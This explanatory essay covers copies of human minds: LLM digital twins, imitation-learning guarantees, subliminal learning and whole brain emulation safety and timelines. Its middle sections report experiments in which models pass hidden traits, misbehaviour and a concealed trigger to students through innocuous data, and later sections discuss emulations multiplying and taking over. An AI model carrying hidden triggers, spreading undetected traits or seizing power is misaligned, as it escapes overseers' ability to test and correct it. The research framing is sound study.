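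The twins scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic information, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The full twins captured differences between people somewhat better, but their answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy.

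Many twins correctly answered factual questions that real participants got wrong, and they failed to show some common biases. For example, people tend to stick with a preselected option, but the twins showed this tendency strongly only in a classic experiment and not in a new one, probably because the classic experiment was in the model's training data. Reproducing the result of a famous psychology experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model has copied the people in it.

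Park and colleagues later repeated one of Peng's checks. Their copies, built from interviews and surveys, agreed with the real person on 73 percent of questions and with an impersonal version of the model on 64 percent, so they captured something individual. Their survey mostly covered subjects people naturally discuss in a long interview, such as politics, religion and family, while Peng's studies often put people in unfamiliar situations. This may explain much of the difference in results, though the two teams also used different models, data and scoring.

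### Copies of people in general

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that copies the typical behaviour of people in psychology experiments rather than that of any one person. The researchers further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, the model predicted the behaviour of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also worked when the experimenters changed the story or structure of a task, and in some entirely new areas.

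Critics deny that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's makers mainly compare its outputs with people's and assume without argument that this is enough. It argues that researchers should compare the internal mechanisms too.

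These objections are right about what good predictions can prove, but they matter less to someone who only wants predictions, as long as the copy stays accurate in new situations. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their twins, and it did worse than an ordinary GPT model. They caution that this may be because Centaur builds on a weaker language model or because they presented the questions in a different format.

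A model without a theory can also help people find one. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using experts' ratings. Centaur's team started with a simple account of the participants' strategy, suggested by another AI model, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the account didn't. They found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had recommended it. The team then replaced the account's strict switch between two rules with a weighted mixture of the two, which predicted choices as well as Centaur did and was easy to understand.

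More recent work copies whole populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or records of individuals. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3 percent of cases, slightly more than two models that run on a provider's servers. On new questions it was less accurate than they were. About 4.7 percent of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 percent for the others. A model can match the distribution and still be wrong about many individuals, because its errors can cancel out.

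### How language models move away from imitation

All these copies rely on language models, which begin as imitators of human text, trained to predict the next word. For each word, the loss is

−log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. If p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.01, it is 4.6. A perfect imitator would give each possible next word the probability with which people would write it. It would therefore imitate a vast crowd of writers, and the text so far would indicate which kind of writer to imitate next.

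Foster and colleagues treat this as behaviour cloning, with human writers as the expert and the next word as the action. A model writing a long answer has to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes, so it could drift like the car. But in their simplified experiments with text, length had little effect on the imitator's performance.

Companies then train the model to be useful. They usually show it examples of good answers, which is still imitation, and then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A common version of the method also penalises the model for moving too far from the imitator it started as. The ideal result is then

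new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator gives a typical human answer 90 percent of the time and a better one 10 percent of the time, and the better one scores one point more. If β is 0.25, the better answer becomes about 55 times more likely relative to the other, and the model now gives it 86 percent of the time.

Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains the model on situations that its own actions led to, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes. But the corrections come from whatever produces the score, so the model becomes less like the people it imitated wherever their usual answers score badly. It can learn to solve problems that most of them couldn't, and may become more polite or better informed than they were.

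This could explain some of the faults in copies of real people. Peng's twins were more trusting than the people they copied, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more relaxed about algorithms in hiring. Peng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human preferences may have contributed, but the original training text or the model's standing instructions could also have contributed.

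Park and colleagues moved a model back towards imitation by training it on other participants' interviews and answers. Its accuracy on the survey rose to 75.2 percent, and its answers had fewer of the usual statistical distortions, such as varying too little from person to person. But it still didn't play the economic games like a human. It was too generous, whereas the ordinary copies had put too much weight on maximising their earnings.

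### What behaviour reveals and what it leaves open

Behaviour is a good guide to what someone does often and openly, including how they speak, the opinions they state and the skills they use at work. With enough examples, a neural network can learn these without any theory of the brain. It can learn even more about a large group, since it doesn't have to match each opinion to a member.

Behaviour often doesn't reveal the reason for an action. Suppose two people never walk down a certain street, one because of a fierce dog and the other out of habit. Their records look identical until the dog dies. A researcher could tell them apart by asking them or by taking the dog away, but would have to think to do so, and people have far more reasons for their actions than anyone could check.

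Rare situations are harder still to copy from behaviour. Someone who has never been offered a bribe has left no direct evidence of whether they would take one. An accurate emulation would include the mechanisms that produce the person's decision, even if nobody knew what they would decide. A copy made from behaviour alone would have to guess from how the person acted in other situations and how other people respond to bribes.

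Behaviour alone also cannot show whether a copy is conscious. Even theories that allow a computer to be conscious, such as global workspace theory, require a certain internal organisation, and two systems organised differently can give the same answers.

Cannell wants to use what we know about brains to build safe AI, so he doesn't need a copy with every memory. Made-up childhood memories might do little harm in a machine that designs bridges. But if its makers want it to have a particular person's honesty, they need to know what it will do when it could gain by lying and nobody is watching, and recordings of that person may contain few examples of such situations.

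## How predictable is a copy that nobody understands?

People predict one another's behaviour every day without knowing how brains work. Someone who has employed a bookkeeper for twenty years can be fairly sure that she will check the figures twice and not steal, because that is how she has always behaved. A faithful copy of her would have the same memories, habits and temper, so her record over those twenty years would also be evidence of how the copy would behave.

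### A guarantee for imitators

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved something similar for programs that learn by watching, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). A *demonstrator* acts in a world that never restarts, and an *imitator* gradually takes over. Earlier guarantees assumed that the learner could start again after each attempt.

The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. Each model also has a weight, which rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's choices well and falls when it predicts them badly. At every step the program does the following:

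1. It picks out the leading models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one leading model of a doctor gives a 70 percent chance that she will prescribe a drug and a 30 percent chance that she will wait, while another gives 40 and 60 percent. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it prescribes 40 percent of the time, waits 30 percent of the time, and asks the doctor the remaining 30 percent. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

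As long as the true model is among the leaders, the imitator acting alone never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would, because it always uses the lowest estimate. Only the questions can add to the total. If q is the probability of asking, then

chance of an action with the imitator in charge ≤ (1 + q) × chance with the demonstrator in charge

In the example, no action becomes more than 1.3 times as likely. These factors multiply over many steps, so the guarantee also depends on the questions becoming rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions do become rare, and that an event extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator.

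The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The true model of the demonstrator must be on the list from the start, and α must be well below that model's initial weight, w, because the chance that the model ever drops out of the leading group can be as high as α/w. The result about unlikely events also requires what Cohen and colleagues call *fairness*, which means that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it.

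One test of the method used an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of about 12,000 client requests each, it asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4 percent of requests, and no client left.

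The proven limit is far weaker than this result. For a single choice between two actions, with w equal to 0.5 and α to 0.01, the formula puts no limit on an event unless its probability under the demonstrator is below about 1 in 10²¹⁴. The theorem therefore shows why cautious imitation should keep disasters rare, but we can't use it to estimate how rare. Cohen and colleagues also accept that a computer model of a real demonstrator will always be slightly wrong, and they have no general advice on choosing α.

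Another difficulty with copying a person is that the scan may destroy the brain. The imitator is safe largely because it can consult the person it imitates, and after such a scan that person could not be consulted.

### A record from a different life

The fairness assumption would probably fail too, because people would treat a copy of the bookkeeper differently from how they treat her. They might talk to it more rudely, trust it less or switch it off at night. The copy could also face circumstances unlike anything in her past.

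If the copy ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, it would experience a weekend in the office as more than five years, and nobody knows how the bookkeeper would behave after five years alone. Without a body, it would lack the signals that normally tell a brain when to eat, rest or calm down, unless its makers supplied substitutes. It might also run for centuries, while no human is known to have lived much past 120. Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for rating brain models puts coping with unfamiliar situations and learning over years in the top category, well beyond what current models can do.

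Making many copies changes the odds even if each one behaves exactly as the original would. Suppose the bookkeeper worked for 5,000 days without stealing, and each day carried the same small chance p that she would. The chance of a clean record is then

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰

If p were 1 in 2,000, this would be about 8 percent, so we can't confidently rule out a risk that high from the record alone. At that rate, a thousand copies working 250 days a year would commit about 125 thefts a year. The real risk is probably much lower, given what her employer also knows about her character and about honest people in general. But the copies would start out identical, so a trick or temptation that worked on one would probably work on many others at the same time.

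An accurate emulation would contain the mechanisms behind the original's reaction to new conditions, but that doesn't help a forecaster who has never seen the reaction. A perfectly faithful copy can still surprise everyone who knew the original, just as people sometimes surprise their friends when they inherit a fortune or go to prison.

The makers could test how a copy behaves under new conditions by running one before relying on others. This might work well for a machine that will do a fixed job for a few months. It is less useful for a copy that will run for centuries, unless the test copy runs much faster than the rest, but that would itself change the test conditions.

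### Checking a copy when the original is gone

All of this assumes the copy is faithful, and researchers could check that only against recordings made before the scan. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, single cells in the human brain can be recorded only in clinical settings and in tiny regions, and even in laboratory animals the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of a lifetime.

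Nobody knows which internal states of the copy should match the original's, either. Even a perfect copy of a chaotic brain would soon diverge from it, so researchers would have to test whether the copy differs from the original more than the original differs from itself on another day. They can estimate this for survey answers, but they don't have even one recording of most of what happens inside a human brain.

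A good test would have to include situations that the builders had not used to make the copy. Before the scan, researchers could record how the person responds to several hundred problems, conversations and games, and withhold some of the recordings from the builders until the copy was finished. The withheld recordings should include unusual cases as well as ordinary ones.

The test should also include deliberate disturbances. Researchers might record how the person behaves when tired, under time pressure or after a mild sedative, and then make the corresponding changes to the copy. If the person becomes slow but careful under the sedative while the copy becomes fast and careless, something inside the copy is wrong, even if the two behave identically when rested.

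Finally, researchers should compare internal activity wherever they have recordings of it. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the first standard benchmarks for predicting future activity from past recordings and a wiring map. These are useful, but accuracy over the next few seconds is weak evidence of accuracy a year from now.

Such a test also needs a comparison with someone else's copy. If a copy of Alice predicts Bob's answers as well as a copy of Bob does, the test has measured only what the two have in common. The comparison would check whether a copy captures a particular person, roughly as a rewired control checks whether a connectome's specific wiring matters.

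Any one person's recordings will be limited, so most of the confidence in a copy would have to come from the method used to make it. If researchers had recorded hundreds of mice in detail, copied them all and found that the copies passed their tests, they would have some reason to trust the same procedure on the next mouse. It is less clear whether they could trust it on a human, because people have abilities, such as keeping a promise for years, that no test on mice can cover.

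### Traits that nobody meant to copy

People can test only for differences that somebody has thought of, but copying may also pass on traits that nobody has identified. If the bookkeeper had an unnoticed prejudice or the beginnings of dementia, an accurate part-by-part copy would obviously include it. More surprisingly, copying behaviour can also pass on a trait that seems unrelated to that behaviour.

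Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

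As a control, Cloud's team trained another student in the same way on numbers from a model with no instruction about animals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the team also found that the effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers, so it apparently depended on their order. A teacher that researchers had trained to behave badly also passed on its bad behaviour through numbers. But the love of owls did not pass between different models, for example from GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

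Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output that the student will imitate. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ. If training penalises the squared difference, one small step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by

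s = η × JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step, as before. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · s = η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher's change affects those outputs at all, the student moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction.

A model with two weights, p and q, shows how this works. Suppose its liking for owls depends on p, and the numbers it writes depend on p + q. The teacher's training raises p by 1, so p + q also rises by 1. The student is trained only on the numbers, and gradient descent matches them by raising p and q by 0.5 each, so the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls. In a student with a different internal arrangement, the numbers might depend on weights unrelated to owls, and matching them would not change which animals it likes.

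The theorem covers only a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed a whole training run in a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs. The student started with the same weights and learned to match only three other outputs of the teacher, which had no assigned meaning, on images of pure noise. It then recognised digits with 55 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent by chance. In about four out of five steps, imitating the three outputs also pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of every step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

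The transfer of traits from teacher to student has limits. Working with small networks, Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that transfer became less efficient if the teacher had moved too far from the starting point it shared with the student. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals and had students imitate only the teachers' answers about digits. Convolutional students picked up almost none of the confusion. To transfer, a trait has to leave some trace in the outputs that the student copies, even if no person can see it.

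### How robust is the effect?

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the number experiment and broadly confirmed it, but the results varied widely. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. When the teacher loved elephants, dogs or tigers, the student named that animal less often than the control did. A Mistral model showed almost no effect.

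Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is mostly a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this interpretation. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. But other ways of restricting the changes to the weights also strengthened the effect, and with far more data it appeared even when all the weights were trained. So LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier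 to produce but doesn't seem to be necessary.

A shared start isn't necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models and looked at the students that named the target animal more readily than any control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of runs produced such a student, and the typical rise in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19 percent did, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. The theorem is a good guide to where the effect is strong, but it doesn't rule out weak transfer elsewhere.

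Later experiments used subtler material than numbers, or more complicated traits. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that favored dolphins rephrase sentences, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, and discarded any version that changed the meaning. A student trained on the remaining versions still named dolphins 18 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's versions. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers from that teacher answered in French to 23.5 percent of such prompts, and never to prompts with men's names. A tester who didn't know about the rule would have little reason to try women's names.

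A tester can also miss a trait by using the wrong conditions. One of Nief's students mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers with the standing instruction used in training, but in only 13 percent without it, close to the original model's 9 percent. A student's internal activity may reveal more than its answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes students trained only on numbers and then shown unrelated pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of the pictures had shifted towards the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the thing in question, although students of owl-hating teachers never named owls as their favourite.

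These experiments apply most directly to AI models that learn from other AI models. A language model does not share starting weights with a human brain, so we have no particular reason to expect it to pick up a person's hidden traits from data unrelated to those traits. The danger is greater for copies of copies. If a company built one emulation and then trained simpler versions on the emulation's outputs, starting from the same weights, the company could spread a trait that it had never noticed and could not find by reading the training data.

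### Forecasting is not explaining

We can predict what a copy will do if its past behaviour is reliably connected to its future behaviour, even if we lack the system-level understanding needed to explain it. A child who has played *Super Mario 64* for years can say exactly what will happen when Mario jumps on an enemy without knowing which lines of code make it happen.

The difference matters most when somebody wants to change the copy. The child's knowledge covers only the game as it is, so it doesn't help anyone make Mario jump twice as high without breaking the rest of the game. The bookkeeper's track record likewise applies only to her mind as it is. If her copy's makers rewrite some of its connections to stop it complaining, the changed mind will have no track record, and they might also have removed its willingness to object to fraud.

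AI developers have already seen a narrow change have broad effects. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Jan Betley and others in which a model that had learned to write insecure code also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming. Keeping the change small is not a reliable safeguard. In Feng's experiments, restrictions meant to keep a model close to its original form made the hidden preferences stronger. Kitkana and Arora removed an unwanted trait cleanly, but only because they knew what it was and could measure it at every step, which they note is often impossible in practice.

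Some changes to the copy are safer because people have experience of how humans respond to them. The makers could teach the copy a new accounting rule, or ask it to complain less, and expect it to respond roughly as a person would. This expectation depends on the copy learning as a human does, so it would not hold for a model with frozen synapses or faulty learning rules.

Editing the mechanism directly requires an explanation of everything the edited part does, including in circuits that seem unrelated to the problem, but not a theory of the whole mind. Without that explanation, the makers can still use trial and error on spare copies, as the builders of the minimal cell did. But a harmful edit can be harder to notice than a dead cell, since a bookkeeper who has become slightly less honest may pass every test for years.

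## Would a copied human mind be safer than a designed one?

Nobody can write down everything people care about, and many researchers fear that a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals would do great harm. A faithful copy of a decent person would already care about most of the right things. Some people have therefore suggested building copies of human minds before AI becomes much more powerful, while others think the attempt would make matters worse.

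### What a human copy would have in its favour

With a copy, the makers would know roughly what they were getting. As Byrnes argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), a kind and reasonably clever person should become a kind and reasonably clever copy, whereas a designed AI might have alien motives and abilities that its makers didn't expect. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.)

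A copy's faults might also be easier to recognise. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a discussion of one plan for copying human brains, Sandberg says that we know the signs that something is seriously wrong with a person, and that human minds usually fail in human ways. An employer can often tell that a bookkeeper is drunk, depressed or hiding something, but nobody has that much experience with a new kind of mind.

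Byrnes suggests running many copies at high speed in a comfortable virtual world, where they could spend centuries of their own time working out how to make AI safe. Governments could also allow copied minds and ban all other human-level AI, or researchers could use a copy as the starting point for something smarter. A reviewer of Byrnes's post adds that a designed AI could study a copy to learn what people value, even if the copy ran too slowly to do useful work. This last use seems the least necessary, because researchers can ask living people what they value, and language models have already learned a lot about human values from what people write.

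### The advantage of a copy that nobody can read

Byrnes thinks the safest copy would be one that nobody understands. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he imagines an unreadable file that perfectly simulates one clever and kind adult. Its owners can run it as often and as fast as their computers allow, but random changes to the file mostly just break the simulation.

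If researchers copied a mind by working out how the brain works, people could also redesign it. They might give it a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or replace all its inborn drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. A careful team could decide not to do this, but if it published its methods, other people would try, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could keep the methods secret for long. He expects at most a couple of years between the first emulation made this way and AI that uses the brain's methods without being a copy of anybody.

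Whether understanding a copied mind makes the world safer depends on who has that understanding. The knowledge that lets the makers repair a copy safely would also let somebody else turn it into a more powerful mind with different goals. This argument is unusual, because people normally expect a machine to be safer when somebody understands it.

An unreadable copy would also be less fixed than Byrnes's file suggests, though harder to improve than an editable one. If it can learn, its owners can reward and punish it. They could make every synapse that responds to dopamine 10 percent stronger and see what happens. They could also create random variants, keep whichever does best on a test, and repeat. Natural selection made human brains larger without anyone understanding them. Each round of selection could change a copy's values along with its intelligence.

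In any case, Byrnes's biological examples lead him to expect that researchers would get the editable kind.

### What could go wrong

People trust one another partly because nobody can do very much alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and eventually dies. A copied mind could make a thousand more copies of itself and wouldn't have to die. The bookkeeper's twenty honest years are good evidence of how she would handle a company's accounts, but weak evidence of what she would do if she and her copies could take over a country.

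The owners of copies would also choose which ones to run. Carl Shulman described where this could lead in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Copies of one person start with the same values, so a group of them might cooperate unusually well, and some might accept deletion if it served the group's aims. Shulman thought competition would favour such groups. He wrote that they could help solve global problems that require coordination, but might also override human values.

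This kind of selection works even if nobody understands how the copied minds work. Suppose a company scanned 1,000 volunteers and made a million copies of the one who worked longest without complaining. None of those copies would be much like an ordinary person. If the company restarted them every morning from a state saved on a good day, they would never grow tired of the job or change their minds about it.

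The first copies might also lack what makes people safe. In Byrnes's theory, the cortex and a few other regions mostly learn, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply inborn drives, including the social instincts behind friendship and morality. If researchers modelled the cortex well and the drives badly, the copy could be as clever as the original but feel no compassion. Byrnes suggests it might be worth running such a copy for about a minute, before it became completely deranged, to ask what felt wrong.

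Even small copying errors could matter. Hanson would be satisfied with a copy that performed like a person on mild drugs, but such a copy might pass an interview and then become a different person over the following months.

Finding faults like these would take a lot of testing, and the copy might be a *moral patient*, a being whose treatment matters for its own sake. Bradley and Saad (2025) write in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI developers should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. These aims conflict sharply for a copied human mind, because frightening a program, resetting it or running 10,000 faulty versions is ordinary software testing, but doing the same to a person would be deeply wrong. A more faithful copy would have a stronger claim to be treated as a person, so its makers could ethically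 run fewer tests on it.

### Emulation first or AI first

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the world would be safer if whole brain emulation came before human-level AI. He considered three possible advantages: people would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, the emulation would inherit human motives, and the takeoff (the rise from human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones) would probably be slower.

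He had doubts about the first two. Psychologists have studied ordinary humans, not humans who run at high speed and can copy themselves. Human motives are also far from perfect, and a copy might not inherit them exactly.

Bostrom also pointed out that even if emulation came first, somebody, perhaps an emulation, would sooner or later build an AI much more capable than any copied human. In that case, people would have to survive two dangerous transitions. If AI came first and went well, it could help people manage the arrival of emulation, so they would have only one major transition to survive.

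Some simple arithmetic shows what this implies. Let a be the chance of disaster if AI comes first. If emulation comes first, let e be the chance of disaster from emulation, and b the chance of disaster when AI arrives later. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − e) × (1 − b) > 1 − a

If a is 30 percent and e is 10 percent, the inequality holds only if b is below about 22 percent, so the emulations would have to remove more than a quarter of the danger from AI to make up for the danger they added. If a were only 5 percent, emulation first would be worse even if the emulations made AI perfectly safe.

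Nobody knows these numbers, but the formula shows why pessimists about AI tend to find emulation more attractive. It also shows how much depends on what the emulations would do with their head start. They might use it for safety research. But as a commenter under Byrnes's post on connectomics notes, the first capable machines might themselves build something worse, and emulations have no built-in protection against doing so, however good their values.

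### Brain-like AI as a by-product

Bostrom also worried about what he called technology coupling. People trying to copy a brain might learn enough along the way to build *brain-like AI*, which uses some of the brain's principles without being a copy of any particular brain. It would have some of a human's intelligence but might have none of a human's values. Bostrom suspected that this would be less safe than AI designed from scratch.

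Some people oppose emulation research because they expect it to produce harmful partial copies before a complete one. A complete copy of a good person might be very valuable, they argue, but long before researchers could copy a whole human brain, they would be able to copy a neuron's way of learning, a patch of cortex or a mouse brain. AI companies could enlarge any of these and train it to do something profitable. On this view, solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be harmful, and a research programme is far more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

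The same opponents object to using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model. Suppose researchers know how neurons respond within a second but not how they learn, and train a network to supply the missing learning rules. The result could behave like a human for half a minute and then gradually stop doing so. Training a system to be useful is easier than training it to be useful in the way a human is, so this shortcut gives up much of the reason for copying a human. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses an extreme version, a network that predicts brain activity the way a language model predicts words. Lisa Thiergart, then of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought such a network might be powerful without sharing human values.

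In reply, some people say that AI companies are progressing rapidly without neuroscience, so a partial brain model would add little. The history of neural networks supports this, because their builders took only a few features from the brain and found the rest by training. The opponents answer that neuroscience has contributed little so far only because it is still at an early stage. They add that anyone who expects an emulation to outdo existing AI must believe that the brain has some useful ability that existing AI lacks. A project that copied that ability would make it available to AI companies too.

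That is a strong reply to people who hope emulations will overtake AI, but a weaker one to people who want copies only because they would have human values. Investors, at least, think AI developers can still learn from the brain. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing brain-inspired AI models that it hopes will use much less power than language models. With that money, it may look for the brain's methods even if nobody funds emulation.

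### The case for mapping connections

Byrnes largely agrees that a project to build human emulations would probably do more harm than good, though he doesn't hold this view firmly. But he wants researchers to map the brain's connections, because he expects the maps to reveal more about human drives than about human intelligence.

Byrnes thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout. A map of it would mainly show what it has learned, just as a trained network's weights show what the network has learned but not how it was trained. Neuroscientists have also already studied the cortex intensively, so he expects a complete map to add little that would help anyone build AI.

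Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as hundreds of specialised circuits. Most have attracted little interest unless they matter for a disease, as hunger circuits do for obesity. Cheap maps would help researchers choose which of the others to study first. If they found out how the brain produces compassion before they found out how it learns, they might be able to build something similar into an AI. If they understood learning first, people could build very capable brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

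Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want maps of the deep brain. They complain that the fragments mapped so far leave out the structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think training a language model on people's ratings changes its behaviour but may not change its drives. A map of human drives might suggest better things to reward.

Byrnes accepts that a map alone would not explain compassion, and even a good explanation might not apply to a language model, which has nothing like a hypothalamus. His argument also depends on his theory of the brain. If the cortex's wiring reveals more about its learning method than he expects, the maps would speed up brain-like AI as well. But even a partial map of human drives could be useful, which gives his proposal an advantage over emulation, where a partial copy of a person might be dangerous.

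### A crash programme

In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad, presented what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding". He hoped to make AI safety researchers faster by copying them, in case nobody could slow AI down.

Davidad argued that someone copying a brain could ignore most of its chemistry. People react within a fraction of a second, so their neurons must respond even faster, and chemicals have no time to drift further than the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else involved in thinking must therefore be electrical, and a neuron's electrical behaviour depends on its outer membrane. The scan would have to show the density of many different proteins in every membrane, and davidad put the chance of this being a serious obstacle at about 70 percent.

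A commenter objected that most valuable thinking takes more than five minutes, rather than three seconds, and may depend on slower changes in the brain. Davidad's upload might have resembled Henry Molaison, known to psychologists as H.M., who could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. A copy with that limitation could not spend ten years on a research problem, though it could answer a question.

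To test the method, researchers would grow *brain organoids*, small clumps of human brain cells, in a dish. They would record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, build a model from the scan and check whether the model's activity matched the recording. This would let them find mistakes before scanning a person. But an organoid doesn't do anything in particular, so a match would not show that the method preserves memories or character. Sandberg feared the researchers would keep adjusting the settings of a wrong model until it fitted the recording.

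Most of the cost would come from the microscopes. Davidad worked it out roughly as follows:

1. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expansion microscopy makes tissue swell by a factor of 11 in each direction, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. A suitable microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the job would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds on one machine.
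3. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time would take about 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion.

Nobody knows whether researchers can work out the proteins from the size and shape of the synapses. If they can, they could use X-rays from particle accelerators instead, which would lower davidad's estimate for the imaging equipment to $3 billion. Faster microscopes could also reduce the cost. More recent rough estimates suggest that about 16,000 of them could scan a human brain in a year, with parts costing $1 billion to $2 billion in total, but nobody has yet combined such fast optics with the staining and expansion the scan would need.

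With an initial billion dollars, davidad would have funded work on organoids, protein labels and microscope factories. He would also have finished copying the worm *C. elegans*, which suggests the field was far from copying a human.

### Could an emulation arrive in time?

In 2014 Sandberg estimated when the first human emulation would arrive, using a computer model that randomly sampled many possible rates of progress. He found a 50% chance that it would happen by 2064. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the complete fly connectome and nearly all the progress in language models.

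In his 2026 essay, Schons estimates that if researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic, and says the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was "not crazy to hope for" a human wiring map in the 2030s. But a software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led work on a fly connectome replied that even a mouse map within about a decade would be somewhat optimistic.

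The largest complete brain maps so far are of flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and others. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

Forecasts for AI vary almost as much, partly because people define the goal differently. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60 percent chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later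 dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

On the fast view, emulation will come far too late to make the first powerful AI systems safe. On the slow view, emulation and powerful AI could arrive at about the same time, but only if Schons's optimistic date is right. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

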